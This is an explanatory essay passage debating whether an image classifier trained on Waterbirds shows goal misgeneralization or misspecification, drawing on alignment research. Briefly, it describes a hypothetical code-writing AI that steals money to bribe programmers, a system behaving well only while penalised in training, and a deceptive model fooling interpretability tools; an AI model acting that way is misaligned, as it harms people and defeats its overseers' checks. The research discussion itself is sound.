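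The bird classifier has the most difficulty meeting the third requirement. If its goal were to report the background, it should label nearly every waterbird on land a "landbird". The network that Sagawa and colleagues trained for 300 passes did so for about 40% of them, and its error rate was no higher in any other group. So when the bird and background conflicted, its answers matched the bird more often than the background. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the class scores were close to the sum of a score for the background alone and a score for the bird alone, so the network seems to combine the two kinds of evidence.

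The word "non-trivial" in the requirement is presumably there to exclude goals such as weighing bird and background in just those proportions, since any classifier does perfectly at the task of producing its own outputs.

Networks that had less opportunity to learn the exceptions fit this view better. After a single pass through the data, the network that Sagawa and colleagues trained was wrong on 93% of its worst group. The network trained on the joined images fits best, in the case where the top half perfectly predicted the label, but its labels are also the hardest to call correct. Kirichenko and colleagues call the bottom half the core feature. But a waterbird label has a meaning outside the data set, whereas if a label always agrees with both halves of an image, nothing in the training set determines which half it names.

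### Why labels may be cleaner than rewards

The main argument for treating classifiers as evidence is that labels give more complete feedback than rewards. A label determines the loss for every output the network could have given, while a reward covers only what the system did. If the label is "waterbird", each training step raises the probability of "waterbird" and lowers the combined probability of the other classes. With two classes, the difference between labels and rewards hardly matters, because "wrong" implies that the other answer was right. With a thousand classes, "wrong" rules out only one. Similarly, an agent that never tries the intended behavior never receives a reward for it.

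When an agent goes wrong, a skeptic can suspect that the feedback never covered the better alternative. Labeled pictures don't have this gap. In the usual version of Waterbirds, the labels even contradict the shortcut of judging by background, because all 56 waterbirds on land are labeled "waterbird".

People can also check labels one at a time. InstructGPT is a contrasting case, although its advice on robbing a grocery store looks at first like a clear example of a model pursuing the wrong goal. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes where InstructGPT's reward came from. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked sets of four to nine model responses to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict their rankings. The language model then received a prompt and produced one response, the reward model scored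 it, and the episode ended.

The contractors might have disagreed about how to rank the robbery advice against a polite refusal, since they agreed with one another on only 72.6% of comparisons, where guessing would give about 50%. They were also told to put helpfulness first during training, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about". A model that learned to follow the training instructions exactly could therefore look misaligned in the evaluation. Even if the contractors had agreed on a ranking, the reward model might not have learned it.

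Some rewards are easier to check. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that in CoinRun the agent receives a reward if and only if it collects the coin. Anyone can confirm this by reading the program. Labels have a real advantage over human ratings and learned reward models, but only a slight one over a rule this simple.

Rules are harder to trust in unusual situations, which are the ones that matter here. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) give a mathematical account of goal misgeneralization in agents. In their example, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that is usually in the top left corner, so going to the corner (the proxy goal) works nearly as well in training as going to the cheese. They call a situation distinguishing if pursuing the proxy there can reduce the agent's reward. Suppose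 that such situations make up a share α of training, that total reward lies between 0 and 1, and that training can end with any behavior whose average reward is within ε of the best possible. An agent that always pursues the proxy loses no reward in ordinary situations and at most 1 in each distinguishing one, so its average loss is at most α. If α ≤ ε, training can therefore produce an agent that pursues the proxy. The harm appears in deployment, where distinguishing situations may be common.

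A rule that used only the background would follow this pattern on Waterbirds. It would lose 5 points of accuracy in training and 50 points on the test set, where half the pictures are conflict images. (The trained network had memorized the exceptions, so the theorem describes the simple rule better than it describes the network.)

The account assumes that the reward is reliable in situations where the intended goal and the proxy diverge. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that research on spurious correlations in supervised learning makes a similar assumption, and that in practice reward functions may be wrong in these rare situations. The assumption is easy to satisfy when labelling birds, because a person can label a gull correctly without having foreseen that it would appear in front of a forest.

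The failure can be reduced without changing the feedback rule, which is further evidence that the rule didn't cause it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept the mouse's reward the same and changed the mazes, using an adversary that looks for layouts where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. This made the agents more robust, though not in every case. Kirichenko and colleagues likewise kept the rule for labeling birds and changed the mix of pictures. If the feedback rule had been at fault, more training under the same rule should not have helped.

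*Outer vs inner misalignment*, an essay on how to classify such failures, offers a more general argument for the same diagnosis. The system receives no further training in the test environment, so the score the reward function would have given its behavior there cannot have caused that behavior. The causes are the rewards it received in training and the way it generalized from them, which depends on inductive bias. If the rewards were correct, inductive bias must be mainly responsible. By this argument, the bird classifier, which was trained on true labels, is a case of goal misgeneralization. However, the argument takes the training pictures as given, and anyone who considers the choice of pictures part of the designers' instructions will say that Kirichenko and colleagues repaired the instructions.

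### What the proponents concede

The definition requires only that an observer can describe the model's behavior as solving some task. The model does not have to represent a goal internally or want anything, so the definition can cover classifiers. For the same reason, meeting the definition does not show that a classifier contains anything like a plan.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues take a narrower view of goal misgeneralization. They call it similar to shortcut learning, but say that it emphasizes shortcut reward functions rather than shortcut policies. A policy is a rule for choosing an output from an input, such as answering "waterbird" when there is water. A reward function scores outcomes, and a capable system can pursue a high score by means that it never used in training. The bird classifier has a shortcut policy, which is enough to count as goal misgeneralization under the definition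 in the technical paper.

Shah and colleagues also concede that they designed many of their examples to show the failure, and they ask for follow-up work on how likely it is in practice. The theorem about the mouse proves that training can end in the wrong goal, but it doesn't model the inductive bias that would make this outcome likely or unlikely. Unplanned cases such as the horse classifier can't provide a rate either, because the published cases are the ones where researchers found a shortcut. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found little evidence that goal misgeneralization was then a major cause of misalignment in general-purpose AI.

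## The view that true labels are not a complete specification

People who count the bird classifier as goal misgeneralization judge the specification by whether each training picture has a true label. Their critics answer that the designers also chose the pictures and the loss, so a training set in which almost every waterbird appears in front of water is a faulty specification even if its labels are accurate. Other researchers doubt that there is a single answer to whether the specification is faulty, because the same classifier counts as a specification failure under some reasonable definitions and not under others.

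### The pictures and the loss as instructions

The critics' argument can be put in terms of what training lowers. Suppose pictures X and labels Y come from a distribution P. The expected loss of a predictor f is then

$$\mathcal{R}_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}[\ell(f(X),Y)], \qquad P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x).$$

True labels guarantee only that P(y | x), the label given the picture, is right. Whoever assembles the data set decides the other factor, P(x), which is how often each kind of picture appears. For example, Sagawa and colleagues put 95% of the waterbirds on water backgrounds.

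D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, apply the idea of underspecification to the whole training pipeline. A pipeline that could return many predictors with similar expected loss may return a bad one even when a good one is available.

The usual version of Waterbirds comes close to this despite its exceptions. Waterbirds on land are 1.17% of the training pictures, so a network could get them all wrong and lose just over one percentage point of average accuracy. Two networks could both have the 97.3% average accuracy that Sagawa and colleagues reported, even if one recognized 97% of waterbirds on land and the other recognized none.

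D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which even the best predictor for the training distribution has to use the shortcut. Their example is a skin-lesion classifier that relied on ink marks around lesions that doctors had judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things the picture doesn't show, so using their marks lowers the loss. In the bird pictures, the species determines the label and the bird is visible, so the best predictor doesn't need the background. The problem is that too few of the pictures show birds on the "wrong" background.

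D'Amour and colleagues also found that pipelines differing only in their random seed, which sets the initial parameters among other things, can produce predictors that rely on different shortcuts. This is good evidence that the training data did not determine which shortcut a predictor would learn. The bird networks described so far, by contrast, all err toward the background, though by different amounts. That consistency suggests a steady inductive bias as well as a gap in the data.

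A toy example from *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), the technical paper behind the proponents' definition, shows how true answers to badly chosen questions can leave the intention open. Alice teaches an assistant to book flights by showing it two of her past choices. The assistant scores each flight by adding up weighted values for its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night, then looks for weights that give her chosen flights the top score. In both examples she took the only nonstop flight on offer. Her choices reduce to three constraints on the weights:

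$$3\theta_{\text{cost}} \ge \theta_{\text{stops}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{night}} \ge \theta_{\text{cost}} + \theta_{\text{stops}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{cost}} + \theta_{\text{night}} \ge \theta_{\text{stops}}.$$

Alice dislikes cost, stops and night flights, and her real weights for them are (−1, −5, −3). These weights satisfy the constraints, but so do (1, −5, 2), which make expensive night flights attractive. The assistant happens to find the second set and later books the worst flight available.

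Every training label here is true, because Alice did choose those flights. A third example with two nonstop daytime flights at different prices would have excluded the wrong weights, since choosing the cheaper one requires θ_cost ≤ 0. Shah and colleagues count the case as goal misgeneralization, but a critic would say that Alice gave incomplete instructions.

The designers' choice of loss matters too, because it determines how much each mistake counts, which a true label does not specify. The label "malignant" is the same whether a missed cancer is as bad as a false alarm or a hundred times worse. An average over pictures gives each picture equal weight, so a group counts in proportion to its size. Designers who cared equally about all four combinations of bird and background would give each combination a quarter of the weight, and waterbirds on land would count about 21 times as much as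 they do in the plain average.

Group distributionally robust optimization repairs this part of the instructions by putting more weight on the groups with the highest loss, without changing the images or labels. But no weighting can help with the version of Waterbirds that has no conflict images, because the missing groups have no examples to weight. For that version, the designers would have to change the images, the model or the training method.

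The two camps classify underspecification differently. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* links it to goal misspecification, while Shah and colleagues attribute goal misgeneralization to feedback that was underspecified rather than incorrect. In the bird case, both descriptions refer to the same shortage of gulls in forests.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* also treats CoinRun as correctly specified, although the coin was at the end of every training level. It is hard to accept this and still call the bird pictures a bad specification, since the set of pictures and the set of game levels are both biased.

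An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its training data contains enough information to tell that goal from the right one. In the shield example, Shah and colleagues trained an agent on 25-step episodes, when monsters are almost always around, and tested it on 200-step episodes. It kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, although in training it had been rewarded for apples and never for shields. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, behaved almost the same as one trained on 200-step episodes. The 25-step episodes contained some of the right evidence, but not enough to change what the agent learned. In the bird example, the 56 waterbirds on land similarly provided evidence for telling bird type from background.

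### Three tests for where the fault lies

Since the two camps mostly agree on what happened, some researchers have tried to settle how to classify it with a general test. One such test compares three objectives that Ortega, Maini and DeepMind's safety team distinguished in 2018. In the version that Shah and colleagues use, the ideal objective is the one the designers want, the design objective is the one they use to build the system, and the revealed objective is the one that best describes what the system does. A failure is misspecification if the design objective differs from the ideal objective, and goal misgeneralization if the revealed objective differs from the design objective.

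For the bird classifier, the wish and the behavior are fairly clear, but the blueprint is not. Shah and colleagues identify it with their scoring function s, which takes both a model and a data set as inputs. If the blueprint is s alone, people can apply it to new pictures, where the network scores badly on gulls in forests, and the failure counts as goal misgeneralization. If the blueprint also includes the training pictures, the network satisfied it almost perfectly, and the fault must lie between the blueprint and the wish. The original wording doesn't settle which reading is right. Analytics India Magazine describes the blueprint as the specification that people use to build the system, and the builders of a classifier use the pictures too.

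Richard Ngo's *Outer vs inner misalignment* describes a simpler version of this test. When a system behaves competently but undesirably in a new setting, the test applies the original reward function to that behavior. High reward means that the designers misspecified the reward, while low reward means goal misgeneralization. For a classifier, the loss replaces the reward. If the network outputs "landbird" for a gull in a forest and the species list gives "waterbird", the loss is high, so the case counts as goal misgeneralization.

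This version relies on a counterfactual label, the label that the designers would have given to a picture they never labeled. That label is easy to determine for birds, using a species list, but harder for InstructGPT, whose raters might have disagreed. Ngo warns that in a very different setting there may be many reasonable ways to extend the original reward, which blurs the distinction.

*Goal Misgeneralization* describes a hypothetical company that trains an AI system to write changes to software, and programmers merge the good ones. The system comes to pursue clicks on the "merge" button, and eventually steals money to bribe people to click it. This is goal misgeneralization if the company specified useful code as the objective, but misspecification if it specified code that programmers approve. The two objectives coincided in training, so nobody had to choose between them.

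The second test avoids imaginary labels by using only the feedback the system received. A failure counts as misspecification if the training feedback was bad, and as goal misgeneralization if the feedback was good but the system still generalized badly. Failure on corrected Waterbirds counts as goal misgeneralization because the labels are true. The original release is a mixture, since some of its labels were false and favored the background. The test has no rule for how many false labels change the classification.

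Ngo refines his view by asking what caused the failure. He suggests measuring this by how much the designers would have had to change the training rewards to prevent it. He attributes the failure to the rewards if a few easily corrected examples had a large effect on the misbehavior, and to goal misgeneralization if a strong inductive bias would have made it hard to prevent by changing the rewards.

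Waterbirds provides a rough version of this experiment. After Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues cleaned up the data, the failure was smaller but still present. Once the labels are true, further label correction can't close the remaining gap.

*My preferred framings for reward misspecification and goal misgeneralisation* (2023), a course project that builds on posts by Ngo and Rohin Shah, looks for causes in the reward, the training environment and the learning algorithm. It attributes the CoinRun failure to the coin's fixed position, but also suggests that a bonus for speed might have helped. That seems unlikely, because running to the end is also the fastest way to reach a coin that is always at the end.

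The threefold division fits the bird example well. Kirichenko and colleagues found that balancing the backgrounds in the training data reduced the failure, and changes to the loss or the learning method can also help. When several different changes would each have reduced the failure, it may not have a single root cause.

| Test | Usual verdict on the corrected bird classifier | What would change the verdict |
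|---|---|---|
| Compare the ideal, design and revealed objectives | Goal misgeneralization, if the design objective is to label birds by species | Misspecification, if the design objective is a low average loss on these particular pictures |
| Check the feedback given in training | Goal misgeneralization, because the labels are true | Misspecification, if good feedback must reward only right answers reached for the right reasons |
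| Look for the root cause | Mainly goal misgeneralization, because correcting labels can't close the remaining gap | A mixed verdict, if the choice of pictures and the weights in the loss count as separate causes |

Leong (2024), in *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment*, attributes much of the trouble to applying these categories to systems with narrow jobs. People first used them for artificial general intelligence, where designers had to write down all of human values, so any omission was a fault in what they wrote. With a narrow system, people expect the training process to cover some things that nobody specified. Leong proposes that they decide explicitly which responsibilities belong to the reward function and which to the training process. In the bird example, they would have to decide which of the two should ensure that the network can recognize a gull anywhere. A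 birdwatcher would probably expect the software to manage that, while an engineer who had seen such networks fail would collect more pictures.

The categories may also be more useful for planning than for diagnosis. A reader of *My preferred framings* made this point about a classifier that was supposed to tell pictures with tanks from pictures without them, but learned to tell sunny skies from cloudy ones. The reader wrote that asking which category this failure belongs to might not be very useful, but that a plan for safe AI could still treat the two problems separately if solving both would solve the whole problem.

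### Right answers for the wrong reasons

The claim that corrected Waterbirds had good feedback assumes that good feedback means rewarding right answers and penalizing wrong ones. A stricter standard would also consider how the system reached its answer. If the network labels a training picture of a gull over the sea "waterbird" because of the water, the loss is low because the answer is right. Under the stricter standard, this low loss is bad feedback because the network reached the answer for the wrong reason.

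Since 95% of the waterbirds appear on water, training could give a lot of this bad feedback even if every label is correct. The classifier's failure would then count as misspecification rather than goal misgeneralization, although the network, pictures and labels are the same.

The stricter standard would reclassify every shortcut learned this way, because using a shortcut means getting right answers from the wrong feature. It would also reclassify the hypothetical system that behaves well in training only to avoid a penalty, a case that alignment researchers usually treat as a central worry about goal misgeneralization. So the phrase "goal misgeneralization under correct feedback" is meaningful only if "correct" refers to the system's outputs, which is how its proponents use it.

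Ordinary training can't meet the stricter standard, because the loss depends only on outputs. Shah and colleagues suggest tools for examining a network's internals. These could help designers select models that produce good outputs for good reasons, although a deceptive model might learn to fool the tools too. Ngo accepts that if such tools let designers reward what happens inside a network, more failures would count as failures to reward the right thing. He considers this an advantage because it turns hidden faults into ones that people can identify and fix.

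This kind of feedback is fairly realistic for image classifiers. Shah and colleagues mention attempts to fix a skin-lesion classifier that relied on patches in the pictures. The method penalizes a network when explanations of its answers conflict with what people already know. The makers of a bird classifier could try using the outlines in CUB to penalize the network for using pixels outside the bird. The critics therefore have a fair point, because the designers had information about which part of the picture mattered and the labels did not include it.

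### Missing labels and incomplete data

Ngo's point about causes is also an objection to counterfactual labels. Training would have produced the same classifier whether the annotators would have labeled a forest gull carefully or carelessly, so it seems odd for the type of failure to depend on that label.

One reply is that the counterfactual label helps designers choose a repair, even though it doesn't explain the network's behavior. If the annotators would have labeled forest gulls correctly, the designers can collect pictures of them and have them labeled. If the annotators would have gone by the scenery, the extra pictures would make things worse. The objection also creates a problem for anyone defending the labels, because if only the supplied data matters, the designers supplied a finite set of pictures in which the background predicted the label almost perfectly.

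*"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* states the critics' view most strongly and illustrates it with evolution. It classes birth control as a fault in the objective, but masturbation as a failure of what the optimization produced. A network that fits its training pictures and then fails on pictures of gulls in forests would count as a fault in the objective, like birth control.

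But no finite data set covers every situation. If every gap is a misspecification, then no training set is ever correctly specified, and "misspecification" no longer distinguishes bad data sets from good ones. The only other failures would be those where the optimization itself fell short. Written instructions have the same limitation. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that a foolproof list of unacceptable behaviors might have to be exponentially long, so designers cannot have a complete guarantee.

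A more moderate version of the critics' view avoids this problem by requiring the data to cover only the distribution shifts that the designers care about and could reasonably expect. Gulls often stand on land, so leaving out examples of this is a fault. The copyright tag on the horse pictures is a less clear case because researchers overlooked it for years. Shah and colleagues regard the difficulty of anticipating what will vary as a central obstacle to fixing goal misgeneralization with more diverse data, even in image classification.

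CoinRun is evidence that a data set can be good enough without being complete. When Shah and colleagues placed the coin at random within the last 20% of each training level, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere in the level, even though it had never seen one in the first 80%. The agent trained with a fixed coin did about equally well when the coin was invisible, which suggests that it had been collecting coins only by running into them. Shah and colleagues still consider CoinRun a clear case of goal misgeneralization. Its reward is a simple rule that applies in the same way wherever the coin is, and the species list works in much the same way for birds.

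The result also makes it harder to separate the specification from the learner. Whether a set of examples is sufficient depends on what learns from it, as the star and moon pictures showed. If the specification must be sufficient to produce the intended behavior, designers can't tell whether they have written one until they know the model's inductive bias. Under that requirement, they have to judge the whole pipeline, as D'Amour and colleagues do, and whether they blame the data or the inductive bias depends largely on which is easier to change.

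### A benchmark with two correct readings

Aligned AI, a company that Stuart Armstrong co-founded, built an image benchmark called HappyFaces in which the labels don't settle what the intended task is. The labeled pictures show smiling people with the word "HAPPY" written across them and unsmiling people with the word "SAD", so every label fits both the face and the word. A smiling face with "SAD" written on it has no correct label yet, because the designers might have wanted either an emotion detector or a text reader.

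An entrant's algorithm also receives unlabeled pictures, in some of which the word and the face disagree. It has to use all of these to produce two classifiers, one for each reading. In the intended use, the system would then show a person one ambiguous picture, ask for its label, and use the answer to decide which classifier to keep. The person would not have to label each ambiguous picture separately.

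The score is the average accuracy over both tasks. A classifier that reads the word perfectly but ignores the face would be right about the face half the time on a balanced test. It would score 0.75 if used for both tasks, so only a higher score shows that an algorithm has separated the two features. The task gets harder as the share of unlabeled pictures in which the word and face disagree falls. DivDis, an earlier method, tends to work best when about half the pictures are mismatched, so that the word and the face are statistically independent. In the Waterbirds training set, only 5% of the pictures are mismatched, though those are labeled.

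An entrant could avoid the difficulty by cropping each picture to the face for one classifier and to the word for the other. That would defeat the purpose, because the entrant would be specifying by hand which features matter. The same step might be sensible in a commercial product.

Shah and colleagues discuss a general form of this approach, in which a system keeps every function that fits the training data and defers to people when those functions give different outputs. They note that a system that requires all the functions to agree may be too cautious to be useful, while one that averages over them depends heavily on the initial plausibility assigned to each. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes a similar safeguard for agents, which would block any action too likely to violate any plausible interpretation of a safety specification.

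The original labels in HappyFaces don't show that the word and the face don't always match, or which one the designers meant. The unlabeled pictures provide only the first piece of information. The second has to come from a person, or from an inductive bias that happens to match what the person wanted. In Waterbirds, the designers had decided which feature they meant before training began, since "waterbird" is the name of a kind of bird. But the network received only a number for one of two classes, without the word's meaning.

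## The view that a classifier has no goal to misgeneralize

Even if correct labels specify the task completely, a system can pursue the wrong goal only if it has a goal, and a bird classifier may not have one. It takes in a picture and outputs one of two words. It never acts on anything, and its answer doesn't affect which picture comes next.

One reason to reserve the term for agents is that it was meant to identify a danger they pose. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues point out that an agent with intact skills and the wrong goal can use those skills to reach arbitrarily bad situations, while an agent that has lost its skills can only cause accidents. A pneumonia classifier that relies on recognizing the hospital can do serious harm, but only by giving wrong answers, and getting better at recognizing hospitals would not help it find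 new ways to cause harm.

The two kinds of failure can also need different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes an agent that plans with two learned models, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that scores those predicted results. Better predictions would usually reduce capability misgeneralization. But if the scores are biased, better predictions can make the agent more effective at reaching the wrong result.

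A bird classifier has no obvious counterpart to these two models. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the earlier layers had learned to recognize birds while the last layer gave the background too much weight, and someone could argue that these layers are the counterpart. But the last layer only weighs evidence about the picture and doesn't score results, and there is no obvious reason why better bird features would make the failure worse.

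### Bugs or features

Langosco and colleagues accept that goal misgeneralization can resemble a supervised model's use of unreliable features, and they call both "competent misgeneralization". But they object that failures of capability and failures of goal are hard to separate in supervised learning. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, the researchers can separate the two formally. Capability roughly corresponds to understanding how the environment responds to actions, and the goal to the reward function. They cite a dispute about adversarial examples to show the difficulty with classifiers.

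An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a classifier get it wrong. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that this happens because networks learn patterns that people can't see, which do predict the labels of ordinary pictures but which a small alteration can reverse. Another explanation is that the alteration exploits a bug, meaning a quirk of one trained network with no basis in the data. On the paper's account, the network is good at something other than what people intended.

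They tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For example, they altered a picture of a dog until a trained network classified it as a cat, then labeled it "cat". To a person, the training set looks mislabeled. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary pictures. Its accuracy was 63.3% when they had chosen the new class at random for each picture, and 43.7% when every picture of a given class got the same wrong label. Guessing would give about 10%, and ordinary training gave 95.3%.

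The 43.7% figure is more informative. If all the dogs are labeled "cat", a network that relies on what people can see will learn to call dogs cats and will do very badly on ordinary pictures. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also help to classify unaltered pictures.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that the other kind also exists. He made alterations that fooled one network while ten others still gave the right answer. These alterations fooled a newly trained network 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for alterations from a standard method. When he repeated the training experiment with them, the new network's accuracy on ordinary pictures was 2.5%, compared with 23.7% with the standard alterations.

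Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they had never meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs. Researchers still use both categories. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial images that use predictive features from "adversarial bugs". It is also debatable whether using these predictive features is a mistake, and *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether they are "real" aspects of the world.

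The dispute supports Langosco and colleagues' point, because when a network labels a dog "cat", the error looks the same whether a bug or a feature is responsible. The researchers had to train new networks on the altered pictures to tell which it was. The dispute is a good reason to be careful about classifiers in general, but it does little to undermine the Waterbirds evidence. The bird classifier is an easier case because people can see the background, experimenters can replace it, and Kirichenko and colleagues' networks recognized the birds well against plain gray.

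An agent's behavior can be ambiguous in the same way. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When they then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went to the gem 89% of the time. It may have learned the goal of reaching yellow things, or it may have failed to tell a gem from a line. Langosco and colleagues count this as goal misgeneralization if the designers wanted the agent to reach lines and not gems.

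### Agents and devices

Their formal definition builds on *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that people can explain a system mechanically or treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The paper turns this into a comparison between describing a system as a "device", a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and describing it as an "agent" by the function it optimizes. Either description can be applied to any system, so the test is which one explains the observed behavior better.

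Let τ be a trajectory, the sequence of situations a system meets and actions it takes. Langosco and colleagues calculate how probable τ would be if an agent pursuing some reward R had produced it, and average this over all the rewards they consider, weighting each by its plausibility η before seeing the behavior. They do the same for devices d:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

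A system shows goal misgeneralization if its reward in the test environment is low and, on average over its trajectories there,

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau).$$

The same quantities indicate which goal the system seems to have, since the probability of each reward R after seeing the behavior is proportional to $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$. For an observer who starts out thinking agent and device equally likely, the probability that the system is an agent is

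$$P(\text{agent} \mid \tau) = \frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) + p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)}.$$

The definition was tested on a 20-by-20 grid, where a system can move up, down, left or right. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| Behavior | Agent description | Device description | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
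| Takes the shortest path to a goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Moves at random from a new starting point, unless it meets the path it had memorized | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Takes the shortest path to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The test clearly separates the second row, which is goal misgeneralization, from the third, which is a failure of capability. But Langosco and colleagues generated all four behaviors from their own rules, so the test doesn't show that trained systems can be separated as clearly. They also concede that sensible weights for the possible goals are generally hard to choose, and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in complex environments. For the agents they trained on video games, they proposed a plausible goal based on what the agents did.

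### One picture and one word

The test works on the grid because a single goal can explain many different moves. The goal of reaching the top right corner explains a step up in one place, a step right in another and a detour around a wall. A device in these experiments responds only to its last move and the type of square in front of it, so it explains such a route poorly. It explains simpler behavior better. Orseau and colleagues found that a system that turned whenever it faced a wall scored as a device, although an observer might think it wanted to avoid walls.

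A classifier's trajectory is one picture and one word. Suppose that it follows some function f from pictures to labels, and define a reward that it earns by giving exactly the answers it does give:

$$R_f(x, y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y = f(x) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An agent pursuing this reward behaves exactly like the device f. An agent pursuing any other reward would choose the label with the higher reward for each picture, and those choices also define a function from pictures to labels (ignoring ties). So agents and devices can produce exactly the same set of behaviors. If the observer gives the two descriptions of each function equal prior weight and assumes the same rate of random errors for both, then $p_{\text{agt}}$ equals $p_{\text{dev}}$ and the probability of being an agent stays at one half.

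Showing the classifier another thousand pictures would reveal more about f but wouldn't change that probability. An observer could give the two descriptions unequal weights, but the verdict would then come from the observer's weights rather than the classifier's behavior. The bird classifier doesn't meet Langosco and colleagues' definition, because the agent description is no better than the device description. But this doesn't show that its failure must be one of capability, since the device description is no better than the agent description either.

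Orseau and colleagues discuss a similar borderline case, the thermostat. It can be described about equally simply as "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" or "keep the temperature close to the setting". For a classifier that relied only on the background, the corresponding descriptions would be "if there is water, answer 'waterbird'" and "make the answer match the background". The thermostat is closer to being an agent than the classifier is, because it changes the temperature that it then measures.

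A system can count as an agent on this test without looking ahead. One part of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, is a network that can choose a move from the current position without searching through possible continuations. A mechanical description of this network would be mostly a huge list of weights, but it is easy to say that it is trying to win. The video-game agents that Langosco and colleagues trained were also feedforward networks, which, like the bird classifier, pass each input straight through to an output. But the agents' outputs, unlike the classifier's, were moves that affected what came next.

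### Looking for a goal inside the network

Other researchers look for goals in what a system computes. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside it. A trained network that does this is a mesa-optimizer, and its objective, the mesa-objective, may differ from the one used to train it. They write that image classifiers are "not, in general, themselves performing optimization". Training optimizes them for low error, much as a designer optimizes a bottle cap, which does no searching itself, to keep water in.

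To meet this standard, a bird classifier would need an internal scoring rule, such as how well a label fits the background, and a search process that applies the rule to candidate labels and picks the best. Its answers to conflict images could not show that it has either, because the definition concerns the network's internal structure. Someone would have to find the rule and the search process inside the network.

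The bird classifier already calculates a score for each of its two labels and outputs the label with the higher score, which could be called a very small search. Hubinger and colleagues don't mean this, since they exclude ordinary image classifiers, but their definition sets no minimum size for a search. They also admit in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for the coherent, unsafe objectives that worry them.

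Their own example of a misaligned optimizer is a lot like the bird pictures. They imagine an agent trained in mazes where every door is red and rewarded for reaching a door. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, it might head for the doors or for the red objects.

In an online discussion of a similar example, a reader asked how a maze agent that had learned to look for red doors differed from a cat classifier that had learned to look for white animals. Both had learned a feature that was reliable in training but later misled them. The writer who had presented the examples answered that the maze agent runs a search, while the classifier just applies a set of rules. The reader objected that some step-by-step algorithm must carry out the classifier's rules, and that this algorithm could probably be described as a search. The maze agent's search, in turn, could be described as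 the rule "return the shortest path to the red door".

The writer conceded that he knew of no simple way to draw the line. He suggested that a dangerous system must at least have a very large set of possible outputs, some of them harmful, and that the difference might be one of degree. Another participant gave the better answer that the difference shows up far from the training conditions. A system with fixed rules works only as long as they happen to suit the new situation, whereas one that plans can revise or replace its rules. For example, a planning agent can look for another route to the red door if someone blocks the usual corridor, but a bird classifier that fails to detect unusual-looking water cannot look for another way to classify the bird.

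Ngo and colleagues use a somewhat looser criterion, which they call planning towards internally represented goals. A system meets it if it regularly predicts the results of its options and picks the ones with results it favors. Their clearest example is PlaNet, an agent that generates many possible action sequences, predicts the result of each with a learned model of its environment, and estimates the total reward with another learned model. To qualify, the bird classifier would have to predict what would happen if it answered "waterbird" and choose that answer because of the predicted result. Its task doesn't require this, because the picture alone determines the best answer.

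The criterion doesn't exclude a network just because it was trained by supervised learning. Ngo and colleagues are open to the possibility that such goals arise from supervised learning alone, for instance in language models that learn to imitate people pursuing goals. They also report that von Oswald and colleagues found internally represented objectives, and a simple algorithm for optimizing them, in networks trained to model sequences.

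Ngo and colleagues also define goal misgeneralization only in terms of behavior. They introduce internally represented goals as a separate idea.

Anyone who rejects the bird classifier as an example of goal misgeneralization because nobody has found a search inside it should, to be consistent, also withhold judgment on the CoinRun agent. Langosco and colleagues, who trained that agent, say that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization and that goal misgeneralization can happen without it.

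### Whether everything has a goal

Defenders of the classifier cases can reply that they never claimed to have found an inner goal, since Shah and colleagues' definition concerns only behavior. People can apply such a definition without understanding a network's internals, and they can use the same test on systems built in very different ways. Langosco and colleagues similarly prefer "goal misgeneralization" to terms that depend on a notion of optimization.

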